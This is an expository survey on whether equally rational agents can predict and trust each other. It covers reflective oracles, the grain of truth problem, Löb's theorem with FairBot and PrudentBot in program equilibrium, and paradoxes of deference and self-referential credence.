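Wyeth and colleagues describe these as games where no move is at least as good as every other regardless of what the opponent does, and where a player can guarantee a better result by replying to the opponent's move than by committing to a move first.

Matching Pennies is such a game, and it shows how the conditions conflict. Let Ada be the matcher, and suppose she follows a deterministic strategy that is a best response to her beliefs, and that Ben anticipates this strategy. By diversity, Ada anticipates the strategy in which Ben works out her next move from the past rounds and shows the other side. Suppose Ben follows that strategy. Each now anticipates the other's strategy, so by learnability Ada learns to predict Ben. Since she responds optimally to her beliefs, she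 should soon win almost every round, but Ben's strategy makes her lose every round.

If the first two conditions hold, then, loosely speaking, neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses. Learning through Bayes' rule will not correct this, even slowly, because a player who gives a strategy zero probability will not come to believe in it that way.

A different theorem drops the conditions on the priors and makes the payoffs uncertain. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved that in some games perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Suppose the payoffs in Matching Pennies change by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range, and neither player knows the other's amounts. A rational player will choose at random only if heads and tails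 seem exactly equally good. After the random changes, such a tie has probability zero, so both players make definite moves. If they learned to predict those moves, the player who was about to lose would switch, and the other player's prediction would be wrong.

Foster and Young describe this as a feedback loop. A prediction changes what one player does, the other player notices and changes too, and the original prediction fails. As a result, the predicted and actual probabilities differ substantially in a positive fraction of rounds. The theorem covers players who learn only from each other's observed actions. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* restates the theorem as an "uncertainty principle", under which rational players cannot learn to predict each other, even over infinitely many rounds, if there is enough initial uncertainty about payoffs.

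One response is to weaken the requirements on the players' beliefs. *Fixed Points in Mortal Population Games* calls the grain of truth requirement very strict and suggests infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent's model of its surroundings can be partial. Another response keeps ordinary probabilities and gives the players a new way to compute them.

### An oracle that can answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give every player access to the same imaginary device. A player can ask this *reflective oracle* whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number *p*. The program may toss coins, and it may consult the oracle too. If it always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

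- If the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

The third rule deals with programs built to contradict the oracle. One such program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the answer should have been yes. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule allows a random answer. Any other probability of answering yes would break one of the first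 two rules.

An oracle that satisfies the rules for one program might break them for another, so Fallenstein and colleagues show that a single oracle can satisfy them for every program. They treat an oracle as an infinite list of probabilities, one for each question. Any such list determines how all the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which probabilities the rules allow. A fixed-point theorem, related to the one John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees that at least one list contains only probabilities the rules allow, given the behaviour it produces.

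### Matching Pennies with an oracle

Ada and Ben can now model each other without getting stuck in a loop. Ada is again the matcher. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Let *a* be the probability that Ada shows heads and *b* the probability that Ben does.

1. Heads is worth *b* to Ada on average, and tails is worth 1 − *b*. She needs to know which is larger.
2. She considers a program that plays out the game with Ben's program in it and outputs 1 with probability (value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2. Here that is (*b* − (1 − *b*) + 1)/2, which equals *b*.
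3. She asks the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. She shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no.
4. Ben does the same. Heads is worth 1 − *a* to him and tails is worth *a*, so his program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*.
5. Suppose *b* is greater than 1/2. The oracle must tell Ada yes, so *a* = 1. Ben's program then never outputs 1, so the oracle must tell him no, and *b* = 0. This is a contradiction.
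6. Suppose *b* is less than 1/2. The oracle must tell Ada no, so *a* = 0. Ben's program then always outputs 1, so the oracle must tell him yes, and *b* = 1. This is also a contradiction.
7. So *b* = 1/2. If *a* were anything other than 1/2, the oracle would have to give Ben a definite answer, and *b* would be 0 or 1. So *a* = 1/2 as well.

Both players show heads half the time, which is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. Each asks the oracle a single question about which move is better, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answer, which has to be random. The calculation always ends because Ben's program, when Ada's question refers to it, only consults the oracle once, whereas Binmore's machines had to run each other.

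Ada therefore has a correct model of an opponent as rational as herself, but the model gives her only the probabilities of his moves. With the oracle, she makes the best choice given those probabilities and still loses half the time. Anderlini's theorem, by contrast, concerns a machine that always makes the right reply to the opponent's actual move.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which each player has two moves, and explain how to extend the method to more. The players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions satisfy its rules. For every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle with which the players choose that equilibrium.

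The oracle therefore also settles which equilibrium they play. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each gets 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. One oracle sends both to the left, another sends both to the right, and a third makes each choose at random. Each driver correctly models the other under any of these oracles, as long as both use the same one.

### A grain of truth for players of equal power

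The rules extend to programs that may never stop. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and no if it outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. Otherwise it can give either answer.

Such an oracle would let Ada pass Ben's examination in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where he asked whether a program outputs 0 or something else. She can ask the oracle about a second program that runs the first and outputs 1 if the result is 0, and 0 otherwise. The oracle answers correctly if the first program stops, and Ben accepts either answer if it doesn't, so Ada doesn't need to know whether it stops. Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles can't be used to determine this in general.

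The same freedom helps to solve the grain of truth problem. The strategies that programs with access to one fixed reflective oracle can follow include all computable strategies. Some of these programs sometimes fail to produce a move, so a prior over the whole set needs a way to complete them. The oracle does this by assigning the missing probability to some move. All the players use the same oracle, so they all complete a faulty program in the same way.

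The set also contains best responses to such priors. A player can calculate the value of each move to any finite precision, but this can't prove that two moves are equally good. The player therefore asks the oracle to compare them, as Ada did, and accepts either answer in a tie. A best response always exists because later payoffs count for less, which makes the distant future negligible.

The main results make different assumptions about what the players know:

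| Result | What the players know at the start | How they choose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues | The game and each other's programs | Highest expected payoff | A Nash equilibrium immediately |
| Leike and colleagues | Neither the game nor the other players' strategies | Thompson sampling | Each player's strategy becomes nearly a best response, with a probability that tends to 1 |
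| Wyeth and colleagues | The repeated game, but not the other players' strategies | Best response to their beliefs | Play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium |

Thompson sampling means choosing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting for a while as if it were true, and then choosing again. Leike and colleagues use it because ordinary Bayesian players can go wrong when they don't know the game. In their example, two players repeatedly play Matching Pennies without knowing which game it is. Each player's prior makes it very likely that any departure from a certain routine will bring zero reward forever. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could do better by changing, but their priors keep them from trying. Thompson sampling makes players experiment enough to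 discover such mistakes.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write in the 2025 paper that the 2016 paper did not fully or correctly solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply respond to their beliefs. They solve it by constructing a suitable prior over the whole set of strategies. They also show that, contrary to what the earlier paper supposed, the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. Players who care almost entirely about the present eventually show heads about half the time in repeated Matching Pennies.

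This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because the set of strategies fails part of the diversity condition. If all the programs are numbered, a player can ask the oracle in each round *t* what program *t* would do, and then do the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set has some number *k*, and this player is certain to act differently from it in round *k*. So no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate the player throughout the game.

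Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because it relies on changing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, which the new setting doesn't allow. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value, so the players can randomise. They have therefore found assumptions under which rational players can learn to predict each other, and Foster and Young's result still holds for players whose payoffs vary continuously.

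### What a real program could do

Leike and colleagues confirm the obvious objection that reflective oracles are not computable, but prove that at least one is *limit-computable*. For each of the oracle's probabilities, a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the correct value. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but the program can't determine how accurate that guess is.

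Their program lists all possible questions and searches for a consistent set of answers. At stage *k*, it tries out probabilities for the first *k* questions, in steps of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs those questions are about for *k* steps and checks whether their behaviour contradicts the proposed answers. If it finds a contradiction, it tries other answers, and if none works, it revises an earlier stage. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program revises it only finitely many times. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to oracles for programs with more than two possible outputs.

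It follows that there are limit-computable strategies with which players learn to respond almost optimally in any computable game with several players, whether or not they know the game. For every positive ε, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This applies only to situations the players actually reach. They may respond badly in others, because they have no chance to learn about them.

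These results answer the claim that equally powerful players can't have correct beliefs about one another without contradiction, but they don't provide a program that plays well within a known time. If a programmer stops the search at some stage, the result is an ordinary program. Anderlini's theorem applies to that program, and the convergence theorems give no guarantee about it.

The assumption that all the players use the same oracle is harder to justify, as Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge. If one driver's oracle sends everyone to the left and the other's sends everyone to the right, each driver will correctly calculate what a rational opponent who shared their oracle would do, and they will collide. Ewerhart's private models allow for such differences, but no longer guarantee that the players are right about each other.

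Wyeth and colleagues speculate that it might be reasonable to assume a shared oracle for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. They find an oracle a more sensible assumption when an agent uses it to predict both itself and its surroundings. For that case, they construct an agent that treats its own future strategy as unknown, predicts what it is likely to do later, and chooses its next action based on that prediction. Its beliefs allow for the strategy it actually follows, so it has a grain of truth about itself.

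## Whether limits on proof length remove the obstacle

No real reasoner has a reflective oracle or can search through infinitely many proofs. In Löb's theorem, □A means that some proof of A exists, however long, so one might object that the theorem doesn't apply to people or computers. If Ben never reads a proof longer than a million characters, Ada only has to trust proofs of up to that length.

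□ₖA means that A has a proof of at most k characters. For any particular k, the objection is right. Only finitely many texts have up to k characters, and Ada's theory can prove of each whether it is a proof of A. If one of them is, the theory proves A, and therefore also "if □ₖA, then A". If none is, the theory proves that □ₖA is false, and the conditional again follows. Ada's theory can therefore prove "if □ₖA, then A" for every statement A, even a false one such as 3 × 5 = 35.

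But a proof of "if □ₖA, then A" may be longer than the proofs of A it covers. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches all proofs of up to k characters for a proof that it will output 0. If it finds one, it outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. A sound theory has no such proof, because finding it would make the program output 1. So the search fails and the program outputs 0. Let A be the statement that the program outputs 0. A is true, but its shortest proof has more than k characters. Since A is equivalent to "□ₖA is false", the conditional "if □ₖA, then A" is equivalent to A, so its shortest proof can't be much shorter than A's.

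The program is a small-scale version of Gödel's sentence G. An agent with a much higher limit on proof length can prove A and can show that Ben is reliable, much as ZFC can prove that PA is sound. If Ada has the same limit as Ben, she cannot prove some of the statements she needs.

### Programs that read each other's code

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what agents with such limits can still work out about each other. Ada and Ben play it once, with the same payoffs as in the repeated version. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so players who choose independently both defect.

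Now suppose each of them submits a program, and the two programs read each other's code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative equilibrium, which economists had found in the 1980s, uses a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If Ada submits it, Ben gets 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 otherwise. But adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

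A program could run its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that run each other get stuck in the same loop as Binmore's machines. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program **FairBot** cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

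This FairBot is an idealisation, because no program can always determine whether a statement has a proof. We consider it first because the case without a limit on proof length is easier to follow.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other to commit first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots with a very high limit on proof length would do, and none answered correctly at first. Most people expect them to defect.

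In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Let A be "Ada's FairBot cooperates with Ben's" and B be "Ben's FairBot cooperates with Ada's". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B. Ben's FairBot cooperates if PA proves that Ada's does.
2. □B → A. The same holds for Ada's FairBot.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
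4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves A and proves B, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The argument isn't circular, because line 4 follows from the FairBots' code alone and doesn't assume that they cooperate. The rest of the argument is Löb's theorem, which has a finite proof. That proof uses the sentence ψ, which is about its own provability, rather than an endless series in which Ada's program proves that Ben's proves that Ada's proves something.

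Line 4 has the form "if X is provable, then X", which Ada could not prove when she wanted to trust Ben's arithmetic. A proof that the FairBots cooperate makes them cooperate because they act on it, whereas a proof of 3 × 5 = 35 would not make the equation true. Similarly, the cure in Smullyan's story works if the patient believes it will.

A proof can bring about a bad outcome in the same way. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default. A proof that both defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

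### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed **PrudentBot**, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

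PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that opponents such as FairBot defect against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that PA lacks such a proof would also prove that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. By Gödel's second theorem, PA can't do that. So PA can prove that an agent searching for proofs in PA will find a certain proof, but proving that the search will fail takes a stronger theory.

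The table gives the payoffs, with the row program's first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Nobody can run these idealised programs, but *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) presents software that efficiently works out what any two of them would do against each other. PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against each opponent in the table, but no program is best against every possible opponent, because for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X.

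### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

A real FairBot has to stop searching at some point, so suppose that it checks only proofs of up to k characters. If k is 10, no useful proof fits, and two FairBots defect against each other. Critch proved that they cooperate when k is large enough, although one might expect a chain of proofs about proofs to exceed any limit.

Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that a program can compute from k. Suppose a theory proves this as a single general statement:

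> For every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

**Critch's theorem** is that the theory then also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The theorem requires a theory that can describe every computable function, introduce abbreviations, and write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as decimal notation does. If a statement has a proof of n characters, let E(n) be a length that is always enough to prove that it has one. The limit f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. If E(n) is proportional to n, as Critch thinks reasonable for practical systems, any limit that grows faster than log k will do. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved, for a specific version of PA, that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for E. E then still grows slowly enough for the theorem to cover FairBot, whose limit is k.

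The proof follows Löb's, with a length attached to each step:

1. Choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. Combining it with a proof that it exists gives a proof of p(k). If k is large, the result fits within f(k) characters.
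3. By the hypothesis, p(k) is then true. So for every large k, if ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters, p(k) holds. This is what ψ(k) states, so ψ(k) is true for every large k.
4. The theory has now proved a general statement about all large k, in a text of some fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. So if k is large enough, ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters.
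5. By step 3, p(k) is true.

The argument still works under the limit because of step 4. A single fixed proof covers every large k, and as k grows, the allowed proof length grows much faster than the number of characters needed to write k.

For two FairBots with limit k, let p(k) be "they cooperate" and let f(k) be k. The hypothesis follows from FairBot's definition, so they cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch extends this to programs with different code and different limits, provided that each program cooperates whenever it could find a proof of its opponent's cooperation within its limit plus an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code.

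The theorem also shows where the original objection still applies. For any particular limit, Ada's theory can prove that no proof within the limit ends in 0 = 1. But if it proved this for all limits in a single statement, it would satisfy the theorem's hypothesis with 0 = 1 as p(k), and would therefore prove 0 = 1. Ada needs the general statement if, for example, she has to approve a successor before anyone has decided how long it will search.

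### Predicting an equal without trusting it

FairBot proves what an opponent with the same theory and the same limit will do. It never proves that the theory is sound, so it doesn't need the inference from belief to truth. If Ada is told only that Ben's program is rational, she can't write down line 1 of the argument above. She needs to know that the program cooperates when it finds a certain proof, which she learns from its code.

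Soundness still matters to whoever submits FairBot, because FairBot acts on what it proves. Barasz and colleagues mention a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". It cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1, even though their theories contradict each other, because the cooperation argument uses only what the theories have in common. But an opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves 0 = 1 can easily exploit the first FairBot. The opponent never cooperates, but the false axiom implies that it does, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0 even though its theory is consistent.

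Even a sound FairBot can't prove everything about an equal. When it meets CUPOD with the same limit, it defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a theory that treats the labels "cooperate" and "defect" alike:

1. Exchanging the two labels turns FairBot into CUPOD, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length.
2. FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates. With the labels exchanged, this is the proof CUPOD searches for, that FairBot defects. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
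3. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. This can't happen, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that really cooperate with it.
4. So both searches fail. FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

CUPOD therefore cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot finds no proof of this within its length limit. The mistake does not lower FairBot's payoff here, which is 4.

Barasz and colleagues conclude that these results do not yet mean that intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly because real agents don't exchange their code perfectly and the computations may be far too long.

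### The cost of searching

A program that searches for a proof by trying every text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so a programmer can put a promising proof first. If two FairBots begin with the proof that they cooperate, they finish almost at once. But the programmer must know enough about the opponent's code to prepare a suitable proof. In 2022, Critch and colleagues left open how much two implementations could differ before an ordinary computer would fail to find one.

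Because of the limit, FairBot will defect against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is so tangled that no short proof shows this. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it gives programmers a reason to write clear code. It also means the outcome can depend on a program's style and notation as well as on what it does.

PrudentBot has a more serious problem, because it has to prove that an opponent's search fails, and such a proof may be longer than any proof that search covers. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to carry over to programs with limits, given suitable parameters. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot whose searches all have the same limit k. When it plays FairBot or a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if the proof fits within k characters and defect otherwise.

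Nobody knows which of these happens. The answer is related to an open question about how long a proof a theory needs to show that it cannot prove a contradiction in n characters or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length must be at least nᵉ for some positive number e, but it is unknown whether about n characters are enough. The natural substitute for PrudentBot's use of PA+1, when proof length is limited, is to allow more characters for its second search. A program must then again search further than another to prove that the other's search fails.

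### Misleading proofs about one's own action

FairBot looks for a proof of what its opponent will do. Asking what the opponent will do *if* one cooperates might seem better. Critch and colleagues define a program called DIMCID that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. They expected DIMCID to cooperate with CooperateBot, which never defects.

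Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program, provided its limit is large enough for that opponent:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects.
2. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" also has a short proof, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. So if "DIMCID defects" has a short proof, it is true. By Critch's theorem, it has one.

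This argument doesn't depend on the opponent. The mistake happens to benefit DIMCID against CooperateBot, but it hurts DIMCID against FairBot. FairBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect and get 1. A program that provably cooperated with FairBot would have got 3.

DIMCID's proof is valid, but its conclusion is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. The conclusion gives no information about what would have happened if DIMCID had cooperated, so it is a bad guide to action. An agent that chooses by proving what follows from each of its options can therefore choose badly without believing anything false.

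The danger depends on what the program does with the proof. Critch and colleagues also define CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A short proof that CIMCIC defects would again prove this statement vacuously, by ruling out the "if" clause. But CIMCIC would then cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound theory therefore has no such proof. CIMCIC cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and no opponent can exploit it.

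### Running the opponent with an exit

Programs can also cooperate without searching for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes one such program, the ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld introduced in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with itself as that program's opponent, and copies the result.

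When two of these programs meet, each run either ends in cooperation or starts another run. With probability 1, some run cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both programs always cooperate. If ε is 0.05, this takes 20 runs on average. This result does not depend on Löb's theorem, and neither program needs to judge whether the other reasons correctly.

Because of the random exit, the program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. A player who always defects against it gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. If ε is at most 2/3, this is no more than the 3 the player would get by cooperating, so two such programs form an equilibrium.

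Oesterheld proves that this program also cooperates with FairBot and CIMCIC. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the new program doesn't always defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot must require opponents to defect against DefectBot only with some minimum probability, set no higher than 1 − ε. Players who choose different methods of securing cooperation can therefore still cooperate with each other.

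### When code is hard to read

Ada can use these programs only if she can read Ben's program, and LaVictoire and colleagues concede that such access would be unusual even among artificial agents. Recent work looks at players who learn less from the code. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) replaces symbolic programs with lists of adjustable numbers, which are closer to the learned systems now in use, and studies them with continuous optimisation instead of proofs.

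Language models can often predict a program's behaviour without proving anything. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code.

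Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs that received each other's code, and let it rewrite them after seeing the results. The first versions analysed the opponent's code much more than later ones did. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and relied on past moves, much like Tit for Tat. The experiment used no formal verification, and repetition alone can explain cooperation of this kind, so it doesn't test whether language models would cooperate as FairBots do in a single round.

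Duclaux and colleagues measured how much a player needs to know about its opponent to cooperate. In their simulations, a program receives a signal that gives only a probability for each of eight programs its opponent might be. It cooperates if it is likely enough to be facing a program it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80% and the signals reflected how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify the opponent exactly. These figures assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the proof-length limit. If they do fit, cooperation still appears when players know enough, but not at a single threshold.

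With partial information, FairBot can be exploited, because its real opponent may differ from the one whose cooperation it has proved. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect.

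## Whether degrees of belief remove the obstacle

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof, but a patient who accepts a diagnosis has no proof that the doctor is right. The patient knows only that the doctor is usually right, which makes the diagnosis evidence. Suppose you give a statement X a probability of 0.5 before you consult an expert. From past cases, you know that the expert believes 95% of such statements when they are true and 10% when they are false. If the expert believes X, Bayes' rule gives:

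P(X | the expert believes X) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

The vertical bar means "given that". The expert's belief multiplies the odds of X by 9.5, so the result depends on your starting probability. If you started at 0.01, you would reach only about 0.09. A second expert with the same record and independent errors would take you from 0.90 to about 0.99. If the second expert had copied the first, their belief would add no evidence. The endless chain of thesis advisors has the same problem.

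Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because you never had to assert "if the expert believes X, then X". That removes the obstacle for a patient and a doctor. It is less clear whether Ada can have a general rule for trusting Ben, or herself, that covers every statement either of them might consider.

### Deference and reflection

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*. To defer to Ben about X is to adopt his credence as your own:

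P(X | Ben's credence in X is r) = r, for every r

This requires more than the calculation above, which used Ben's belief only as evidence. If Ben is certain of X (r = 1), the rule makes X certain too, so full deference includes the inference from belief to truth as a special case.

Ada is justified in deferring to Ben if they began with the same credences and Ben has since learned everything Ada knows and more, updating by Bayes' rule. Any evidence that would bring Ben to a credence of 0.7 would bring Ada to 0.7 too, so if she learns only that his credence is 0.7, she should adopt it. She must be sure that Ben meets these conditions. If she has evidence he doesn't have, or suspects that he is overconfident, she should go back to treating his opinion as evidence instead of deferring to it.

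In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule for one's own future opinions, the *reflection principle*. It requires your present credence in X to be r on the supposition that your credence in X will be r at some later time. Your present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences you expect to have. If Ada thinks a test is equally likely to move her credence to 0.9 or to 0.3, her credence should be 0.6 now. Anyone who expects to update by Bayes' rule meets this condition. Van Fraassen also argued that people who violate the principle will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

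But some people should violate the principle. Suppose you expect that at midnight you will be drunk and 99% confident that you can drive home safely. You shouldn't be 99% confident now, even on the supposition that you will be then. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) rejects both the principle and the betting argument. A defender can limit the principle to changes of mind that come from learning. Under that version, you should trust your future self if you already think you will be better informed and will reason well.

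A matching rule for the present would be that, given that your credence in X is r, the probability of X is r. Suppose you are 95% sure that you recognise a man who committed a crime, and then learn that witnesses who feel as sure as you do are right only 70% of the time. It seems you should become less confident, which you can't do while treating your own credence as an expert's. *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (Christensen 2007) raises the same worry about ideal agents, since even a cognitively perfect agent might be uncertain that she is perfect. So an agent can have perfect credences without knowing it, just as a theory can be sound without proving that it is sound.

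### Credences that undermine themselves

Deference can fail because the expert is drunk or has poor eyesight, but it can also fail for reasons unrelated to the expert's competence. Suppose Ada defers to Ben, and let X be the statement "Ben's credence in X is below 0.5." If Ada learns that Ben's credence in X is 0.3, then X is true, and she should be certain of it rather than 30% confident. If she learns that his credence is 0.7, then X is false, and she should be certain that it is false. Ada should not adopt Ben's credence in X, whatever it is, because once she learns it she can work out whether X is true.

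A weaker rule has the same problem. Suppose Ada's rule is that each statement is at least 90% likely to be true if Ben believes it. The rule fails for the statement "Ben does not believe this statement", which is certainly false if he believes it. It may still be accurate for the statements Ben usually considers.

Michael Caie showed in 2013 that Ben is in difficulty too. According to Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Caie needs to assume that Ben can tell, more confidently than not, whether his credence in a statement is at least 0.5.

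1. Suppose Ben's credence in X is at least 0.5. Then he is more than 50% confident that it is at least 0.5, and so that X is false. His credence in X is therefore below 0.5.
2. Suppose it is below 0.5. Then he is more than 50% confident that it is below 0.5, and so that X is true. His credence in X is therefore above 0.5.

Both cases are contradictory, so Ben can't have this much self-knowledge if his credences obey the laws of probability. Caie argued that rational credences sometimes shouldn't obey them. We can see why by adding up the squared differences between Ben's credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If his credences in X and "not X" add up to 1, as those laws require, his total error is at least 0.5, which he gets by giving each a credence of 0.5. If he instead gives 0.5 to X and 1 to "not X", X is false and his total error is only 0.25.

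Catrin Campbell-Moore showed in 2016 that X also defeats a weaker rule, which requires only that Ada end up on the same side of 0.5 as Ben. Adam Elga's 2013 proposal does better. When you learn an expert's credences, you may learn something the expert didn't know, so Elga proposes that you defer to what the expert would think after learning it too. If Ben's credence in X is 0.3 and he finds this out, he will also become certain of X, so he and Ada agree.

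Elga's proposal is about deferring to whatever credences are ideally rational, and Schechter shows that it still faces a paradox. In most cases the proposal implies a very weak principle, that one should have zero credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". This is closely related to Moore's paradox ("It is raining, but I don't believe it"). The paradox for Elga's proposal uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "The rational credence in L is 0."

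1. By the principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0.
2. The second half of that statement is equivalent to L, so the whole statement is too. The rational credence in L is therefore 0.
3. L is equivalent to this, so L is true.
4. We have just proved L, so the rational credence in L is not 0, which contradicts line 2.

The argument doesn't use proof by contradiction or assume that every statement is true or false, so several familiar ways of escaping the Liar paradox don't help. Schechter considers giving up the weak principle, but thinks this would amount to giving up the search for any acceptable principle of the kind. Accepting the contradiction isn't enough either, because a similar argument modelled on Curry's paradox makes every statement certain.

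Another way out is to deny that L has a rational credence. *How to express self-referential probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) develops a related theory in which some sentences have only a range of probabilities. One could also divide credence into levels, so that each level applies only to statements about lower ones. This avoids the paradox much as a descending chain of theories avoids Löb's theorem, and it prevents an agent from having credences about its own credences at the same level.

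### An argument for one's own infallibility

*Ramsey + Moore = God* (Chalmers and Hájek 2007) derives something close to the soundness schema from two ideas that many philosophers accept. The first is a test for "if" statements from an essay by Frank Ramsey, published in 1931. On a common reading, you should accept "if p then q" exactly when you would accept q if you accepted p and considered q. The second is that it is irrational to hold Moore's paradoxical combinations of beliefs.

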